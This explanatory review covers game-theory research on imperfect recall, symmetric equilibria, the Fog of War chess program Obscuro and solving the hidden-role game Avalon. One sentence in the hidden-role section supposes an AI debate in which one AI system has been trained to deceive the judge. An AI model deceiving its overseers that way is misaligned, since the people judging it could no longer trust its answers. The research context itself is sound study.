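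The driver can check this plan in more than one way once he is on the road. Under the plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so when he comes to an exit, it is the first with probability 3/5. Suppose he considers changing only what he does now. Exiting earns 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, or 8/5 on average. Continuing earns 2 on average at the first exit, given what he will do at the second, and 1 at the second, which also averages 8/5, so he has no reason to change. If he instead supposes that he will make the same decision at the other exit, 2/3 is again the best probability of continuing.

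These two tests don't always agree. For example, a forgetful player might choose left or right twice and earn 2 for two lefts, 1 for two rights and 0 otherwise. Always going right passes the first test, because going left just once would reduce the payoff to 0, but it fails the second, because going left both times earns 2. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), by Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld, Conitzer, Sandholm and colleagues, compares the two tests with Nash equilibrium. It links the first test to causal decision theory and the second to evidential decision theory.

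A game with forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium. In the coin game, suppose a single forgetful player takes the roles of both Ann and Bob and must randomize separately at each move. Carol can answer any strategy this player chooses with one that holds the player's average payoff to −1/2 or less, but the player can answer any strategy of Carol's with one that earns at least 0 on average. One of them can therefore always gain by switching.

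Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete when a small error is allowed, even in two-player zero-sum games. Strategies that pass the first test always exist, and finding one approximately is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium when players forget nothing. The weaker concept is thus easier to compute, but a strategy that satisfies it can earn only half of what is possible, as in the left-right game.

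### Equilibria that respect symmetry

Two identical players can face a problem much like the driver's. Suppose two copies of a machine each choose radio channel A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise. One choosing A and the other B would be an equilibrium, but if nothing distinguishes the machines, they have to use the same strategy. If each chooses A with probability p, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

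A symmetry of a game is a way of relabeling its players, actions or both that leaves the game unchanged. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025), Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld, Sandholm and Conitzer study how hard it is to find symmetries and the equilibria that respect them. Identifying a game's symmetries is in general as hard as standard problems about matching the structure of graphs, which have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

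Knowing the symmetries doesn't generally make an equilibrium easier to find. Finding a Nash equilibrium that respects a given set of them is PPAD-complete, just like finding any Nash equilibrium. If all players share the same payoff, as the two machines do, the problem is CLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a point where gradient descent would stop. Without the symmetry requirement, an equilibrium of a shared-payoff game in table form is easy to find, because the players can pick the entry with the highest payoff. For two-player zero-sum games, however, the paper gives a polynomial-time method that finds an equilibrium respecting all of the game's symmetries without identifying them first.

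## Programs tested on Fog of War chess and Avalon

Fog of War chess is far too large to solve exactly, so Zhang and Sandholm have judged their programs for it mainly by match results. Zhang and four colleagues were able to solve Avalon, a party game of secret allegiances, exactly for five and six players.

### Why poker methods fail in Fog of War chess

In ordinary chess, a program can choose a move by looking only at the current position and what might follow. This doesn't work in games with hidden information, because the best move in one position can depend on what the player would do in others. If a poker player bets only with good cards, for example, opponents will fold to every bet. Earlier poker programs, including Sandholm's, handled this by considering every position in the common-knowledge set, the smallest set of positions such that both players know the game is in it, both know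 that both know this, and so on.

The set has at most about 1.6 million members in two-player Texas hold'em, one for each way to deal two private cards to each player, but it can have more than 10^18 in Fog of War chess. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) show how very different positions can belong to the same set in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. In position A, White has moved its knights to c3 and h3, and Black has advanced pawns to g5 and d5. In position B, White has moved a knight to f3 and a pawn to h3, and Black has a pawn on e5 and its queen on h4.

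If the game is in A, both players know that it isn't in B, because they can see their own pieces. Both also know that both know this, and the statement stays true with up to eight repetitions of "both know" but is false with nine. A method based on common knowledge would therefore have to consider B when choosing a move in A.

### Knowledge-limited subgame solving

In *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), Zhang and Sandholm proposed ignoring the higher levels of knowledge. In one of their examples, chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and two players, here called Ann and Bob, each choose heads or tails, with payoffs that depend on the number. Ann learns only which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on contains the number, and Bob learns only which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains it.

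Suppose Ann learns that the number is 4 or 5. Bob might then think it could be 3 or 6. If it were 3, Ann would think it could be 2, and continuing in this way brings in all 100 numbers. Ann's program has a strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and improves it as follows:

1. It computes a new strategy for 4 and 5, the only numbers still possible.
2. It keeps 3 and 6 in the calculation, because Bob may believe in them, but assumes that Ann would follow the blueprint there.
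3. It discards all the other numbers.

In a longer game, the program repeats this at every turn, with its last solution as the new blueprint.

The earlier methods were safe, meaning they could not make a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint. Exploitability is how much a player stands to lose against an opponent who knows the strategy and replies perfectly. The new method lacks this guarantee. Suppose instead that Ann learns the exact number, Bob learns nothing, and Bob wins if both make the same choice, whatever the number. Ann's blueprint plays heads 52% of the time. When the number is 7, her program calculates a correction while keeping the other 99 numbers fixed at 52% heads. The best correction is to play tails on 7, which lowers the overall share of heads to about 51.5%. But the same calculation gives tails for every other number too, so Ann always plays tails and Bob can win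 every time.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that some protection returns under any of three conditions:

- The program adds each new solution to its blueprint permanently but uses it only in later games. Exploitability then never rises.
- The program recomputes its strategy only in situations selected before play, no two of which the opponent could confuse. In the example, it could do so for the number 7 alone.
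- The blueprint is already a Nash equilibrium. An opponent may still be able to exploit the result, but only by giving up equilibrium play and becoming exploitable too.

They tested the method without these protections on ten small games and variants, starting from deliberately flawed blueprints. It reduced exploitability in nine of them, by 1% to 100%. In the tenth, the game with overlapping pairs of numbers, exploitability rose more than sevenfold.

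Computing a blueprint for the whole game of Fog of War chess was impractical, so the 2021 program searched a limited number of moves ahead and used the ordinary chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the positions it reached. It beat a simpler version of itself by 59.5 to 40.5 and won all but two of more than 20 games against one of its creators, rated about 1700 on Chess.com. It then lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, whose rating of 2416 was the highest on the site's main list for the game. The program often gained a large advantage but lost it in the endgame by playing too pessimistically.

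### Obscuro

The successor, Obscuro, also computes a new strategy for the positions that only the opponent still considers possible. In the number game, it would recompute Ann's play for 3 and 6 as well as for 4 and 5. This extra computation helps the program plan longer bluffs. In one game against itself, Obscuro captured a piece with an undefended bishop, and Black couldn't safely take the bishop because an unseen queen might have been defending it.

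Obscuro keeps a list of all the positions consistent with what it has observed. The list averaged about 17,000 positions in a sample of 1,000 games, and the program works from a few hundred of them. One part of the program solves the current game tree while two others extend it. When they extend it, one side tries new moves and the other keeps to its current strategy, so the program doesn't search lines that neither side would choose.

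To measure what each change contributed, Zhang and Sandholm played Obscuro against versions of itself that lacked one feature, at five seconds a move. Counting a draw as half a win, Obscuro scored 58.0% against the version without the change to subgame solving and 53.3% against the version in which both sides explored. Limiting randomness mattered more, as Obscuro scored 70.2% against the version without that limit. Obscuro chooses among at most three moves, and plays only the most likely one when it can't find a strategy that looks safe.

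Knowledge from ordinary chess mattered even more. Obscuro scored 81.9% against a version that replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple formula based on material and the number of visible squares. That version still scored 55.0% against the 2021 program, so the improved search also helped.

| Obscuro's opponent | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 | 85.1% |
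| People rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| The top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% |

In the games against people, each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move, and Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. Zhang and Sandholm left out 17 other games, for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. If all 17 were counted as losses, Obscuro would still have won 83% of the games.

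### Is Obscuro superhuman?

The claim that Obscuro is superhuman rests mainly on the 20 games against the top-ranked player. They took place over two days, so the player could study the first ten games overnight. Obscuro won 16–4, which would be unlikely between equal players (p = 0.012), but the size of its advantage is uncertain. If the games were independent, a 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning is about 56% to 94%. The game is also volatile, and most of the 20 games were decided by one side losing material to something it couldn't see.

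Other researchers have since run longer tests. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their program for a real-time strategy game beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

The human opposition was strong for a chess variant. Chess.com listed 19,150 active Fog of War players in April 2025. Chan won the site's 2024 championship, and six of the eight quarterfinalists held the title of FIDE Master or International Master, the two ranks below grandmaster, according to *O.G. Of Fog Of War FM Chan Wins Community Championship*. Zhang and Sandholm don't name their top-ranked opponent, so it is unclear whether Obscuro has played Chan. They chose the fast time limit because people rarely play Fog of War chess slowly, so the matches don't show how Obscuro would do against someone with an hour to think.

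Such matches also cannot show that Obscuro is hard to exploit. Someone who played it thousands of times, or a program trained specifically to beat it, might find a weakness that one person missed in 20 games. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that their method has no worst-case guarantee. They estimate that Obscuro's final strategies were typically within about half a pawn of equilibrium, but this estimate covers only the part of the game it had searched and relies on Stockfish's evaluations. The same problem exists in reconnaissance blind chess, another variant with hidden pieces. The best program in a 2022 contest outperformed all of the previous year's entrants, but Gardner (2023) reports that nobody had a practical algorithm that was unexploitable.

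Even perfect play sometimes loses, so Obscuro's losses don't prove it has a weakness either. After White moves a pawn to c4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5, White can bring its queen to a4, where it attacks the black king along a diagonal. Black can't see the queen, and the rules give no warning of check. Always guarding against this would weaken Black's play too much elsewhere, so Obscuro occasionally takes the risk and loses its king on the next move.

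Exact results exist only for very simple positions. *Endgames in Fog of War Chess* (Gehnen and Stannat, 2026) proves that a king and queen can always beat a lone king, but a king and one rook can't guarantee a win, although they can in ordinary chess.

Zhang and Sandholm also call Fog of War chess the largest turn-based game, measured by hidden information, in which a program has reached superhuman level. That claim, still in the March 2026 version of their paper, looks out of date. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues announced a superhuman program for Stratego in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025). Each Stratego player secretly arranges an army, and there are more than 10^66 possible arrangements, according to Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*.

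### Games with secret allegiances

In the team games discussed earlier, everyone knows who is on which side. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study games in which only a minority of players, here called spies, know this. They suggest that the model could also describe computer networks with compromised machines, or AI debate, in which a judge must decide which of two AI systems to trust when one has been trained to deceive. All their experiments use Avalon.

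A hidden-role equilibrium is a strategy for the majority, including a way of communicating, that gives the majority the best average result against spies who know the strategy and respond as well as they can. Nash equilibrium would be too weak, because a team can be stuck with a bad plan that no member can improve alone. The majority must also commit to its strategy first. If the spies committed first, the majority could agree on a password the spies couldn't know, which would expose everyone's role at once.

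Such an equilibrium is hard to search for directly because the players could exchange messages in endlessly many ways. Carminati and colleagues begin by adding a trusted mediator who is always on the majority's side. They prove that the majority loses nothing if its members tell the mediator what they know and follow its recommendations. The mediator also has to advise the spies, because it may not know who they are. Spies can lie to the mediator, but they give themselves away if they send a report that no honest player could have sent.

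This leaves a zero-sum game between the mediator and a single opponent who controls all the spies. If the original game tree has H nodes and there are at most k spies, the new tree has at most H^(k+1) nodes, so an algorithm can solve the game in polynomial time when the number of players is fixed.

The players can then replace the mediator with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets a group compute a result together without revealing each person's information. This works if more than half of the players are honest and each pair can exchange private messages. Without private messages, finding the value of the game is NP-hard. If the spies can't coordinate perfectly, finding the value is coNP-hard even with private messages.

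For example, suppose five players each choose 0 or 1, one of them is a spy, and the majority wins only if all five choices match. With public messages alone, the majority can win only 1/16 of the time. A mediator can raise this to 1/6 by picking at random from the 12 patterns in which at most one player's number differs from the rest, and privately telling each player their own number. When one player's number differs, the majority wins only if that player is the spy and chooses the opposite of what they were told. A spy who is told 0 faces six equally likely patterns. In four of them, another player has the different number, so the majority has already lost. In the other two, the other players were all told 0 or all told 1, and the spy can prevent a match in only one of these cases.

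### Solving Avalon

Avalon has two spies when five or six people play. The group sends some players on each of up to five missions, and any spy who goes can make the mission fail. The majority needs three missions to succeed. In many versions, one member of the majority is Merlin, who knows who the spies are, but the spies still win if they name Merlin at the end. Mordred is a spy whom Merlin can't identify. Percival, on the majority's side, knows that two particular players are Merlin and the spy Morgana, but not which is which.

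Five-player Avalon has at least 10^56 information sets, meaning situations that a player can tell apart. Carminati and colleagues reduced the games to roughly 100 million positions or fewer, using simplifications that they argue leave the winning chances unchanged:

- The mediator chooses who goes on each mission, which removes the votes. The spies also gain nothing from further coordination, so the polynomial-time method applies.
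- The mediator sends only groups that might contain no spies, and includes anyone it knows to be loyal whenever possible.
- Once a mission succeeds, the following ones do too, until one needs a larger group.
- With five players, both two-person missions succeed automatically. With six, only the opening mission does.

The table shows the results when both sides play optimally.

| Special roles | Majority wins, 5 players | Three missions succeed, 5 players | Spies then name Merlin, 5 players | Majority wins, 6 players |
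|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 30.0% | – | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 100% | 33.3% | 75.0% |
| Merlin, Mordred | 41.0% | 66.9% | 38.7% | 52.5% |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 27.8% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 55.8% | 90.5% | 38.3% | too large to solve |

The five-player game without special roles is easy to check. After the simplifications, three missions remain, each for three people, and the majority needs only one to succeed. There are ten possible trios and the mediator can try three of them, so the majority wins 3/10 of the time. Paul Christiano worked out the values in the first two rows by hand in 2018, and the computed values match his.

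With two Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing about the spies, but he can still help the majority by privately identifying himself to the mediator. This gives the mediator one player it can trust if nobody else makes the same claim. If the mediator didn't know who Merlin was, the majority would win 3/10 × 2/3 = 20% of the time, since the spies would name Merlin correctly in a third of its successes. Knowing who Merlin is leaves the mediator only six possible trios, so three attempts find the right one half the time. To make Merlin harder to spot, the mediator also sends a second player on all three missions. The majority then wins 5/18 (27.8%) of the time. The spies can't lower this by also claiming to be Merlin.

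Exact solutions took hours to tens of hours on a machine with 64 processors, but a close approximation took less than ten minutes even for the largest game. Carminati and colleagues expect people to find most of the strategies inscrutable. People usually play Avalon by talking in front of everyone and can't run cryptographic protocols at the table, so these percentages don't predict how often the majority wins in practice. It remains unclear whether any algorithm can find the equilibrium in finite time for games with only public messages.
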